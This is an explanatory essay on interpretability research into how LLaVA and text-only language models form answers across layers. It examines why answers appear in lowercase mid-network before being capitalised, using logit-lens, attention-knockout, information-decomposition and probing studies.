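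Another test would be to capitalise the options in the question ("Wood or Metal?") and change nothing else. If the lowercase peak shrank and a capitalised one appeared in the same layers, copying would explain much of the original peak. If the lowercase peak did not change, the model would be producing the lowercase form for some other reason.

### Leaving out the wrong answers

Keeping only correctly answered questions is sensible because the correct answer is then also the printed answer, so one curve tracks both. But this choice guarantees that the capitalised curve ends high. If the model printed "Wood", then "Wood" must be the most probable token after layer 40. Only the curve's path to that point was not determined in advance.

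The selection also hides the cases that would best test whether the upper layers leave the content alone. Take 1,000 questions of the "wood or metal" kind, with invented numbers for which option leads in the middle layers and which one the model finally prints:

| Leading option in the middle layers | Model prints the right answer | Model prints the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right one | 820 | 30 |
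| Wrong one | 80 | 70 |

The model is 90% accurate, and its upper layers reverse the choice in 110 cases, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 80 and a right answer to a wrong one in 30. Restricting the analysis to correct answers removes the whole right-hand column, including all 30 cases in which the upper layers made the answer wrong. The 80 corrected cases remain, but they make up only 9% of the 900 questions left, so they would lower the lowercase peak only a little on an averaged curve.

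The 70 cases in the bottom right corner are also missing from the data, and they would have supported the claim. In those cases the model already favours the wrong material in the middle layers and then prints it with a capital letter, as expected if the upper layers only adjust the spelling. Testing the claim requires knowing how the errors divide between the two rows, but the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed contain no errors.

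They could have kept the errors by tracking the model's own answer instead of the correct one. For a wooden door that the model calls "Metal", they would have recorded "metal" and "Metal" alongside "wood" and "Wood". The supplement reports that LLaVA-1.5-13b got almost 10% of the ChooseAttr questions and almost 13% of the ChooseRel questions wrong, which suggests that there were enough errors to study.

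The 80% threshold adds a milder bias by favouring question types that are easy for the model. On easy questions, the answer may become readable earlier, or with a higher probability, than on hard ones. The "about halfway" result comes from questions that LLaVA-1.5-13b can answer, mostly from groups in which it rarely fails.

### What the averages hide

Each published curve averages between 570 and 1,000 questions, and very different sets of individual profiles can produce the same average. A lowercase peak of 20% could mean that the lowercase answer, such as "wood", gets about 20% in every question, or that it gets nearly 100% in a fifth of the questions and almost nothing in the rest.

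The averages put bounds on how many questions have a lowercase probability above one half in a given layer. Where the average is 20%, at most 40% of the questions can be above one half, since a larger share would push the average over 20%. So in the type with the lowest peak, the lowercase answer does not have a majority of the probability in most questions at that layer. Where the average is 70%, at least 40% of the questions must be above one half. If fewer were, the average would be below 70% even with those questions at 100% and all the others at 50%.

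One of the four models apparently skips the lowercase stage and goes straight to the capitalised form, so LLaVA-1.5-13b might do the same on some questions. An averaged curve would show this only as a lower peak.

The gradual fall of the lowercase curve is ambiguous for a similar reason. Each question's answer might switch from lowercase to capitalized ("wood" to "Wood") within a single layer, but at different layers for different questions. If equal numbers of questions switched at each of the twelve layers from 24 to 35, the average would fall in a straight line. A slow conversion within each question would produce much the same plot. A histogram of each question's crossover layer would distinguish these two cases and also show whether yes/no answers switch at the same depth as nouns.

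### The step from "wood" to "Wood"

Zhang and colleagues observed the change of case but did not intervene in it. Their curves show only that one form declines while the other rises, so they overstate the result when they write "converted to uppercase" in their conclusion.

They also did not ask the model for a lowercase answer, which would have required only an extra instruction in the prompt and the same logit-lens readings. Suppose the model complied and the profile stayed the same up to the middle layers, but "wood" then kept its lead to the end. The fall of the lowercase curve would then depend on the required format rather than on depth, which would be good evidence that the upper layers determine the written form. If the two prompts already produced different hidden states in the middle layers, a linear probe might predict which form the model was going to print before the capitalised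 word appeared in the logit-lens readings. In that case, the choice of form would begin earlier than the published curves suggest.

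## Why does the answer appear in the middle layers?

The answer probably appears in the middle layers because the last position has little to base an answer on until then. The answer to "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" depends on both the picture and the question, and the last position starts with neither. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, picture information reaches the question's positions in the lower layers, and the last position takes information from those positions in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues traced this route by blocking parts of it and measuring how much worse the answer became.

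### Attention knockout

The method, attention knockout, comes from research on text-only models. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to find out how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To stop position $t$ from drawing on position $s$ in some layer, the experimenter changes one entry of the attention mask in every head of that layer:

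$$M_{t,s} = -\infty$$

This sets the attention weight to zero, as the mask already does for later positions. The rest of the model runs as usual. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so they grow, and position $t$ takes in more from the other sources. A knockout therefore has a small effect beyond removing one source.

The experimenter records the probability of the answer in the normal run, $p_1$, and the probability of the same answer with the path blocked, $p_2$, and reports the relative change:

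$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

Suppose the model gives "Wood" a probability of 80% in the normal run and 32% after the knockout. The relative change is (0.32 − 0.80)/0.80, or −60%. If the probability had fallen only to 56%, the change would be −30%, and the model would still print "Wood", because no other token could have more than 44%. So a 30% drop shows that the model has become less sure, but it doesn't show that the model gets the answer wrong. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses the same kind of blocking but measures the change in accuracy, which changes only when the model's answers do.

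Blocking the path in a single layer usually has little effect, because the same information may have crossed in an earlier layer, which Geva and colleagues call leakage, or may cross in the next one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and colleagues did the same with nine layers at a time. For each layer, they blocked the path in that layer and the four on either side, then plotted the result at that layer.

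The width of the window greatly affects the results. Zhang and colleagues tried several widths on the ChooseAttr questions (the "wood or metal" kind). The table gives the largest drop for each width, estimated from the scales of their plots.

| Layers blocked at once | Question to last position | Image to question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 7 | 25% | 70% |
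| 11 | 50% | 70% |
| 15 | 60% | 70% |

Blocking the last position from attending to the question across the standard nine layers causes a drop of up to about 30%. Nine separate drops of 2% would add up to only 18%, so the other layers seem to compensate when one is blocked. There is probably no single layer in which the answer moves to the last position.

A wide window locates the important layers less precisely. A drop plotted at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14, and any of them could have caused it. When Zhang and colleagues report a drop at "layers 0–4", those are the centres of the windows, and the blocked layers run as high as layer 8. A single important layer would affect nine neighbouring points on the plot, so a drop can start up to four layers before the important layers and continue up to four layers past them.

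### The route through LLaVA-1.5-13b

Here are the main results for the 40-layer model, all with the nine-layer window.

| Blocked path | Centre of the window | Change in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image to question | layers 0–4 | about −60%, averaged over all six question types |
| Image to question | around layer 10 | about −21%, averaged over four types; less for CompareAttr and LogicalObj |
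| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about −30% (ChooseAttr) |
| Image to last position | any | almost none; slight for QueryAttr |
| Last position to itself | any | almost none |

The two drops for the image-to-question path still appear when Zhang and colleagues block one layer at a time, so the wide window does not create them. The widest windows actually merge the two drops.

To see what the model transfers at each depth, the researchers used GQA's boxes around objects in each photograph to separate the image patches that show the objects in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches accounts for most of the early drop, while blocking the object patches accounts for most of the drop near layer 10. The researchers conclude that the question's positions first receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects.

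Some patches don't represent their own part of the picture, which could make the split unreliable. Image encoders produce a few vectors with unusually large magnitudes that hold information about the whole image. Zhang and colleagues removed these (3.3 of the 576 patches on average) and got the same result. A remaining problem is that the two groups differ in size. If the objects fill a small part of the photograph, blocking the other patches cuts far more connections than blocking the object patches, and may do more damage for that reason alone. This can't explain the drop near layer 10, where the object patches matter more. But it makes it less certain that the early transfer carries a general impression than that the later one carries object details.

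The model does not recover from the early drop, even though a window centred on layer 2 leaves everything from layer 7 upwards open, including most of the layers of the later transfer. Either the later transfer depends on information the question's positions have already received, or the early blocking damages those positions in a way that later layers can't repair. The drop is much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7b.

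Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, also find that most visual information enters the text positions in shallow layers. They report that in deeper layers the image positions interact mostly with each other.

Information also moves between words within the question. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, it moves from the rest of the question to the two options in lower layers, then from the options to the last position in higher layers. In the three question types without options, the last position depends more on the other words than on the nouns that name the objects. The word "dog" in "In which part of the image is the dog?" therefore seems to contribute mainly through the words around it.

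The 30% drop for the question-to-last path is the largest of the six. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement for the last token of the answer and got similar results, with plot axes that extend to about 18% for ChooseRel and about 7% for LogicalObj. These losses are small for a path that is supposed to carry the answer. The most natural explanation is overlap between layers, since the effect grows quickly as the window widens, but the wider windows were tested only on ChooseAttr.

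Blocking the last position from attending to the image has almost no effect, so the last position can do without direct access to the image within any nine-layer stretch. Blocking the last position from attending to itself also has no effect, but this shows only that it doesn't need to attend to itself. Its hidden state is still there, because each layer adds to that state rather than replacing it.

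Image information does not always reach the answer through the question's positions. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced the answer to "What is the main object in the image?" by disabling the attention heads that carry image information to particular text positions. The information went to the last position and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is to speak, and no significant amount went to the question's positions.

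The two studies' results may differ because of the questions they use. "What is the main object in the image?" names no object and offers no options, so no word in it obviously matches a detail of the picture, while "wood or metal?" has two words that could. If so, the route that Zhang and colleagues found depends on the question mentioning what it is about, as nearly all of theirs do. But the studies also use different methods, and only applying the same method to both kinds of question could show whether the questions explain the difference.

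### How the timing fits

The order of the transfers fits the logit-lens curves well. Windows centred near layer 10 reach up to layer 14, so the question's positions should have received most of the relevant information from the picture by about then. The last position receives information from these positions in the middle layers, where the probability of the lowercase answer also rises sharply. Zhang and colleagues say the rise starts when the picture and question have just been combined, while the transfer to the last position continues.

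They place this last transfer in the "higher" layers in the abstract, the "middle" layers in the body of the paper, and the "upper-middle" layers in their conference slides. The difference matters because a transfer that began only in the upper layers would come too late to explain an answer that is readable halfway up. The body describes the plotted results directly, and only its version fits the rise of the lowercase answer.

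Still, the knockouts measure only changes in the word the model outputs, so they can't confirm that this transfer causes the rise of "wood". A direct test would block the path from the question to the last position in, say, layers 12 to 20 and take the logit-lens reading at layer 20. If "wood" no longer rose, that would show that the transfer causes the rise.

Geva and colleagues came closer to such a test in GPT-2, a text-only model with 48 layers. They took the vector that attention adds to the last position in each layer and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix to find the token it favoured most. For 68.2% of the queries, the favoured token in at least one layer was the word the model then printed. When they blocked attention to the subject ("Beats Music"), the figure fell to 30.2%. The layers where the favoured token matched the printed word were also those where blocking the subject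 did the most damage to the final answer, with drops of up to 60%.

They also checked whether attention was just moving a finished answer. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. The attention step raised it to first, so attention was selecting the relevant fact from the many held at the subject's position. It would be useful to know whether the same is true of "wood" in LLaVA.

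Attention knockout doesn't test the feed-forward half of each layer, so Zhang and colleagues ran another test in which they set the output of one half to zero at the question's positions for nine layers in a row. They compared the ten most probable words at each of those positions, after the last layer, with the words from a normal run. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Removing the feed-forward networks from the lowest layers reduced the similarity by about 90%, while removing attention reduced it by about 60%. They conclude that feed-forward networks contribute more to building the combined meaning. But removing nine of them in a row disrupts nearly everything that follows, and the test doesn't distinguish lost meaning from general damage.

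The route explains why the last position can't have the answer, in any form, much earlier than the middle layers, but none of this explains why the letter is lowercase.

### Captions instead of a picture

The model could have learned the middle-layer transfer when its developers trained it on images. To check, Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna-1.5-13b, the text-only language model from which LLaVA-1.5-13b was built. They replaced each picture with a dense set of captions and repeated the knockouts on two of the question types.

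Information again moved from the question to the last position mainly in the middle layers. This suggests that LLaVA inherited the timing from its language model. If so, the answer appears in the middle layers because that is where this language model collects the relevant information from a question, with or without an image.

Blocking the last position from attending to the captions lowered the answer's probability in the lower layers, while blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect at any depth. One possible reason is that a caption can contain the word "wood" in a form the language model can already use, whereas an image patch needs more processing first. Zhang and colleagues don't test this, and say only that captions and questions go through distinct stages. They also don't report logit-lens curves for the caption runs, so we don't know whether Vicuna goes through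 a lowercase stage on the same questions.

### Measuring information instead of blocking it

A different approach is to estimate how much the hidden states reveal about the answer at each layer. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, both with 32 layers, on the same six types of GQA question. They used a method called partial information decomposition, which splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

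$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$X_V$ is the average hidden state over the image positions, $X_L$ is the average over the question's positions, and $Y$ is the score of the correct answer. $R$ is information found in both sources, $U_V$ is information found only in the image positions, and $U_L$ is information found only in the question's positions. $S$, called synergy, is information available only when the two sources are combined.

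Answering "What is the door made of?" about a photograph of a wooden door and a metal bed is an example of synergy, because it requires both the question, which identifies the object, and the photograph, which shows the material. But $X_L$ comes from hidden states that may already contain information from the picture, not from the question as typed. Once those states contain the answer, that information counts as purely linguistic.

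Wu and colleagues estimated the four parts at every layer, from at least 900 questions of each type. These are their figures for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, in bits:

| Question type | Shared ($R$) | Linguistic ($U_L$) | Visual ($U_V$) | Combined ($S$) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChooseAttr | 1.13 | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.71 | 19.03 |
| ChooseCat | 7.74 | 15.40 | 5.31 | 3.54 | 31.99 |
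| ChooseRel | 0.13 | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 20.11 |
| CompareAttr | 0.22 | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 25.60 |
| LogicalObj | 0.07 | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 13.62 |
| QueryAttr | 0.03 | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 23.32 |
| Average | 1.55 | 18.05 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 22.28 |

Wu and colleagues put the linguistic share at about 82%. The visual part peaks at layer 0 or 1 and then declines, while the linguistic part dips around layer 13 and starts to climb steeply around layer 19. LLaVA-1.6-7B follows nearly the same curves, with a correlation of 0.96 across layers, but the two models share an image encoder and have closely related language models. Wu and colleagues call the pattern modal transduction, meaning that the model translates visual evidence into its language representations early on and forms its answer in those representations.

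The numbers need some caution, and Wu and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the absolute values. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but the table gives nearly 6% on average and 11% for ChooseCat. The paper also defines the shared part as the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions, which would force either $U_V$ or $U_L$ to be zero in any single estimate. Both are well above zero for ChooseCat in the table, so some step of the calculation must differ from the description. The totals are also hard to interpret. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, but the total for LogicalObj is 13.62, which is possible only because the target is a continuous score.

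Part of the pattern also follows from the model's design. The image positions can't draw on the question, so each layer computes their hidden states only from the image positions in the layer below and a fixed opening text. As depth increases, the full set of these states can only keep or lose information about the answer, though averages over them need not follow this rule exactly. A falling visual part is therefore close to what one would expect even if no information had moved to the question.

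Wu and colleagues addressed that problem with a knockout test. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they blocked the image-to-question path in all 32 layers and predicted that the visual part, the combined part and the total would all rise, because the visual information would be stuck at the image positions. All three rose for ChooseRel (by 18%, 26% and 9%) and LogicalObj (by 8%, 10% and 4%). The other four types did not fit all three predictions. In CompareAttr, the visual part fell by 86% from an already tiny value, and in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the combined part and the total fell slightly.

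This support is weak, and it fits poorly with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that blocking the same path for only nine layers sharply reduced the answer's probability in all six types, including ChooseAttr and ChooseCat. The linguistic part for ChooseRel even rose by 8% under the knockout, though the question's positions could no longer access the picture. Possibly, Wu and colleagues recomputed the target, the answer's score, with the path blocked. If so, the question's positions could still predict that score well, even when the blocking had made the model wrong. The measure would then show how well the hidden states predict the model's behaviour, not how much they reveal about the picture.

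The results from the two methods agree on the broad order. In both, the main visual contribution comes low in the network, and the question's positions matter much more than the image positions later on. This fits the finding that a related model keeps its accuracy without image tokens in its last 20 layers. The results agree less well on the middle layers. The steep climb that Wu and colleagues found starts at layer 19 of 32 and continues into the upper layers, where the last position has probably already received much of the information it needs. They did not measure the last position, so their study can't show when the answer arrives there.

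Their finding that synergy plays a small role is the least secure. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the same four-way split to predictions read with the logit lens and found that synergy typically peaks in the middle-to-late layers, often weakens, and then jumps at the last layer as the linguistic part drops. Both studies find that linguistic information builds up in the later layers, but the first describes the final step as a decision made almost entirely in language, while the 2026 paper describes it as the point where picture and text combine most strongly.

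## What do the upper layers do to the answer?

In one text-only model, the upper layers capitalise words by adding much the same vector to the hidden state, whatever the word is. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) showed this in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* by taking the vector from one prompt and using it to capitalise words in others. Their main model, GPT2-Medium, has 24 layers and was already old in 2023, and nobody appears to have tried the same intervention on a vision-language model. But this result is still the closest thing to an explanation of how "wood" could become "Wood".

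### A vector that capitalises

The prompts came from a test about coloured objects. Each one lists objects in words and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first, with "a silver keychain" in the list and "Silver" as the answer. The real question follows, with "a brown sheet of paper" in the list, so the model should answer "Brown". As with "wood or metal?", the word appears in the prompt in lowercase and the model has to capitalise it.

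Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position and saw the lowercase word rise to the top before the capitalised one replaced it, about two-thirds of the way up the layers. The ranks of the two words, plotted by layer, cross in an X. Prompts about capital cities gave the same X, with "Poland" first and "Warsaw" second, in models of up to 176 billion parameters. So a crossover alone isn't a sign of formatting, since "Poland" and "Warsaw" differ in meaning.

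The intervention had four steps:

1. Run a prompt that calls for a capitalised colour, and record the vector that one late feed-forward network adds at the last position.
2. Write a meaningless prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, such as "table mug free brown table mug free brown table mug free".
3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 (the last six, counting from 0) with the recorded vector.
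4. Check whether the top token is now "Brown" instead of "brown".

The capitalised word came first in 53.5% of cases. Before the intervention it ranked about fifth on average, and the vector raised it almost every time. The vector also worked on words that weren't colours. Similar vectors for capital cities and past tenses succeeded much less often (21.3% and 7.8%). The capitalising vector also worked well in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

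Adding the vector in only one layer raised the capitalised word, but not to first place, and the boost was about the same for every layer from 18 upwards. Merullo and colleagues think several layers each push the hidden state in the same direction.

Subtracting the vector makes the word lowercase. GPT2-Medium answered 41% of the original colour questions correctly when intact and 4.5% without the feed-forward networks in the top third of its layers. Putting the capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while using its negative lowered it to zero, as one would expect when the correct answer needs a capital.

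Another experiment separates form from content more cleanly. If the worked example ends in "silver" instead of "Silver", the correct answer becomes "brown", which needs no capital. Merullo and colleagues gave models both versions and removed feed-forward networks from the top down. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 of them reduced accuracy by 17% on the lowercase version and by 73% on the capitalised version, which left the latter at 1%. Without those networks, the model could still find the right colour but could no longer capitalise it. This is good evidence that, in a text-only model that can copy the answer from its prompt, the late feed-forward networks mainly supply the answer's written form.

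### What a fixed vector can and cannot do

Suppose LLaVA's upper layers also add a fixed vector $v$. Leaving aside normalisation, this changes each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture. The lead of "Wood" over "Metal" changes by

$$(e_{\text{Wood}} - e_{\text{Metal}}) \cdot v$$

which is the same for a wooden fence as for a metal one. A fixed vector can lift all capitalised words above their lowercase counterparts, but it can't pick the right one. The hidden state must already favour "Wood" over "Metal" before the vector arrives, even while "wood" outscores both.

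This makes the stronger version of the claim easier to test. If the upper layers only add such a vector, the lead of "Wood" over "Metal" should change by the same amount for every picture. If the lead grows for wooden fences and shrinks for metal ones, the upper layers also add information about the content.

How well the vector works also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. GPT-2's tokenizer stores "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". To capitalise "purple", the vector has to make "Pur" more likely, and "Pur" also begins many other words. Merullo and colleagues found that the vector worked worse on 100 words whose capitalised form splits than on 100 whose capitalised form is a single token. In LLaVA, the change from lowercase to capital is probably less tidy for such words too.

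Feed-forward networks seem to matter for the answer in the late layers of vision-language models. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the correct token's lead over its competitors in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Feed-forward networks supplied 47.6% to 82.1% of the growth in this lead around the layer where it peaks. *V-SEAM* (2025) applied the logit lens separately to the attention and feed-forward outputs in LLaVA. Attention began to produce answer words such as "yes" around layer 9, while the feed-forward networks did so consistently only after layer 15. In the last layer, the feed-forward output favoured the final answer, and the attention output favoured line breaks and full stops. These results are consistent with feed-forward networks capitalising the answer, but neither study tested capitalisation separately, and the logit-lens readings in *V-SEAM*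 involve no intervention.

### "Yes or no" against "1 or 0"

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, came closer to separating an answer from its form in a vision-language model. They changed only the requested format of the answer, from "yes or no" to "1 or 0". This is a larger change than adding a capital, because the two formats share no letters.

Yu and Lee used photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and asked "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." They kept only the photographs for which the model confidently answered "yes". For each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the dog's breed, which is irrelevant to the question, from the hidden state at the last position. They wanted a difficult distinction because a probe that only had to recognise animals might not be sensitive to small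 changes in the hidden state.

They then left the probes unchanged and tested them on new photographs with altered questions:

| What changed | Example | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "image" becomes "picture", or "show" becomes "feature" | yes |
| Object | "animal" becomes "plane" | no |
| Format | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | 1 |

If accuracy drops at some layer, the altered question has changed the hidden state there in a way that affects the probe's predictions. Yu and Lee counted only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the question, so the drops don't come from the model's own mistakes.

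In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the wording or the object had little effect on probe accuracy in layers 1 to 4. In later layers, even trivial rewording lowered accuracy. At layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" reduced it by about 40%. From around layer 14, accuracy recovered when only the wording had changed, but not when "plane" had replaced "animal". With the "1 or 0" format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined.

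Yu and Lee interpret the rise as the stage where the model decides on an answer, since both formats require the same decision. They interpret the decline as the stage where the model prepares the answer in a particular written form. They ran the same tests on two other models.

| Model | Layers | Decision | Formatting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 to 15 | from 16 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 10 to 15 | after 15 |
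| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 10 to 20 | 21 to 28 |

LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B has a profile close to that of LLaVA-1.5, even though it has about four times as many image tokens and a language model trained on different text. Qwen2-VL spreads the decision over many more layers and moves into formatting more gradually. Yu and Lee attribute this to the architecture of its language model. That's plausible, but Qwen2-VL also differs in its tokenizer, training text and image encoding, and it is the only model of its kind in the comparison.

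The main weakness is that the probe predicts the breed, not the answer. Suppose the "1 or 0" format shifts every hidden state at some layer by a vector $\delta$. The scores of a probe with weights $W$ then shift by $W\delta$, and the probe may predict the wrong breed even though the breed is as easy to read from that layer as before. A drop in the probe's accuracy therefore shows only that the format moved the hidden state in a direction the probe uses. Training a second probe on the "1 or 0" prompts would show whether any information about the breed was lost.

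The rise in layers 12 to 15 is also ambiguous. The hidden states under the two formats could become more alike because they share a decision or because the difference in wording fades, as apparently happens with "picture" and "feature" a layer or two later.

The results for the upper layers are easier to interpret. The probe works there when the model is about to print "yes" and does worse when it is about to print "no" or "1". So the hidden state depends heavily on the next token, whether that token changes the answer ("no") or only its form ("1"). I trust this finding more than the exact boundary at layer 15.

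A better probe would predict the answer itself. One could train it on pictures with and without animals, using the "yes or no" answer format, and then test it with the "1 or 0" format. If it transferred well in layers 12 to 15 and badly above them, the case for a decision independent of format would be much stronger. Yu and Lee couldn't do this with their data, because the answer to their training question was always "yes".

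The reported timings are also a little hard to reconcile. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that the logit lens finds no real lead for the correct token in LLaVA-1.5 up to layer 16, and that the lead begins to emerge around layer 21. If the answer is settled by layer 15, it must be encoded in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. If the lowercase answer appears about halfway up in the 7B model too, it appears at the start of what Yu and Lee call formatting, not before it.

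Content and format may share the upper layers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied text models that grade text with a number. It found one group of features (directions that respond to a particular kind of input) in the last feed-forward layers that indicated a numerical format for every prompt, and a smaller group that encoded the rating. The format became visible from about layer 25, but the rating was still present in those layers.

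### Late choices of language and script

Text models also go through a stage like the lowercase one when they write in other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models a few French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without one. The correct continuation is "花" ("flower"). In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one showed up in the logit lens. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and "花" overtook it only near the top, spiking in the last five layers. The curves look very much like those for "wood" and "Wood".

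It's tempting to say that the model translates into English first and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues argue against this, partly on the basis of a quantity they call token energy. It measures how far a hidden state $h$ points in the directions that the unembedding matrix can read:

$$\text{energy}(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t} \cos^2(h, e_t)}{c}$$

Here $e_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, $v$ is the vocabulary size, and $c$ is the average squared cosine between the token vectors. In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed near 20% up to layer 70, including all the layers where English dominated. It then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant.

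So most of the hidden state lay outside what the logit lens can decode, even while "flower" looked like a confident prediction. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold a concept that lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, because nearly 90% of the training text was English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word in the required language. Similarly, the middle layers of LLaVA might hold the concept of wood in a state that lies closer to "wood" than to "Wood".

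Training data seems to affect which word lies closest. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that the detour through English was weakest in Aya-23-35B, which had more multilingual training data, and strongest in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual of the models it compared.

A follow-up from the same group, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), tested the idea by intervention. The researchers ran Llama 2 7B on two translation prompts, the first asking for "book" in Italian and the second for "lemon" in Chinese. They then used activation patching to copy the last position's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

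| Layer of the swap | What the model then favoured |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A swap between layers 12 and 16 transferred the language but not the concept. The last position therefore held the output language by about layer 12, several layers before it held the concept. In the logit-lens curves, though, the Chinese word takes over only in the last few layers.

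This matters for the LLaVA result because the logit-lens curves for translation also seem to show content first and form second, yet in this experiment the model had fixed the form first. A late crossover shows when the form becomes readable through the unembedding matrix, which may be long after the model has settled it. The order isn't universal, however. Dumas and colleagues point out that a parallel study of factual questions by Fierro and colleagues found that the concept came before the language.

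Dumas and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for one concept across several languages and inserted the average into a translation prompt. The model translated the concept better than before, which suggests that the languages share a representation of it, since averaging separate representations should have made the translation worse. They found support for the same conclusion in six other models, including Llama 3 8B.

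Another comparison is to change a word's script while keeping its language the same. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked text models to rewrite a Malayalam word in other scripts, such as Devanagari or Greek. In the upper layers, pieces of the word in Latin letters often ranked first before the target script appeared, although neither the input nor the output used Latin letters.

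Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control the script. They ran the model on Hindi sentences in Devanagari and on the same sentences in Latin letters, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other. Five heads, all between layers 20 and 30 of the model's 32, had most of the effect on the script. When they copied these five at every step of the reply, the model switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying them only for the first token worked on 36% of the prompts, and copying five random heads never worked.

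Going from Devanagari to Latin letters was harder. Copying the top five heads at every step worked on 77% of the prompts, and copying the top ten narrowed the gap between the two directions. Zeroing the top ten heads made the model switch to Latin letters on 20% of the Devanagari prompts, but never made it switch from Latin to Devanagari. Latin script seems to be the model's default unless certain heads make it switch. Lowercase could also be a default, since BLOOM kept its lowercase answers when it lost the networks it needed for capitals.

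However, Merullo and colleagues found their effect in feed-forward networks, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues found theirs in attention heads and didn't test the feed-forward networks. The two mechanisms could work together, with attention bringing in the required form and the feed-forward networks applying it. Nobody has looked for either in LLaVA.

### Sharpening a prediction

The upper layers also do work unrelated to written form. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers from text models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and changing the middle layers did the least harm. From this and other measurements, they propose that a model works in four stages. It first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns those features into candidate next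 tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. Some neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and others strongly lower the scores of a few. Those that raise scores appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth, or layer 34 in a 40-layer model. Those that lower scores outnumber them in the last few layers.

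Neurons of the second kind could be lowering the score of "wood" while others raise the score of "Wood". The probability curves can't confirm this, because the probability of "wood" would fall anyway as that of "Wood" rose. Testing it would require comparing the score of "wood" with the average score over the vocabulary. If the score of "wood" falls relative to that average, the upper layers are suppressing the lowercase form as well as raising the capitalized one.

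But sharpening alone can't explain the crossover. If the upper layers only made the model more confident, "wood" would increase its lead over "Wood", because it was already ahead. Something must specifically favour the capitalised form. Lad and colleagues also caution that their stages overlap, and they derived them from averages over many kinds of token in models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

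*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar process of guessing and then refining, in which early layers favour words that are common in general and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. Frequency might help explain the lowercase stage, since most English words appear more often in lowercase than with a capital, and a model might favour lowercase before it settles the form. However, the guesses in that study come much earlier and have little connection to the context, whereas "wood" in LLaVA's middle layers is already a specific answer.

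The number of layers that refine an answer can vary with the input. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) counted the layers between the one where the correct token first reaches the top rank and the one from which it keeps that rank. When a question came with several documents, the count was higher if the relevant document was in the middle than at the start or end. The study is small and includes no interventions, but it's a reason to report crossover layers for each question instead of one number per model.

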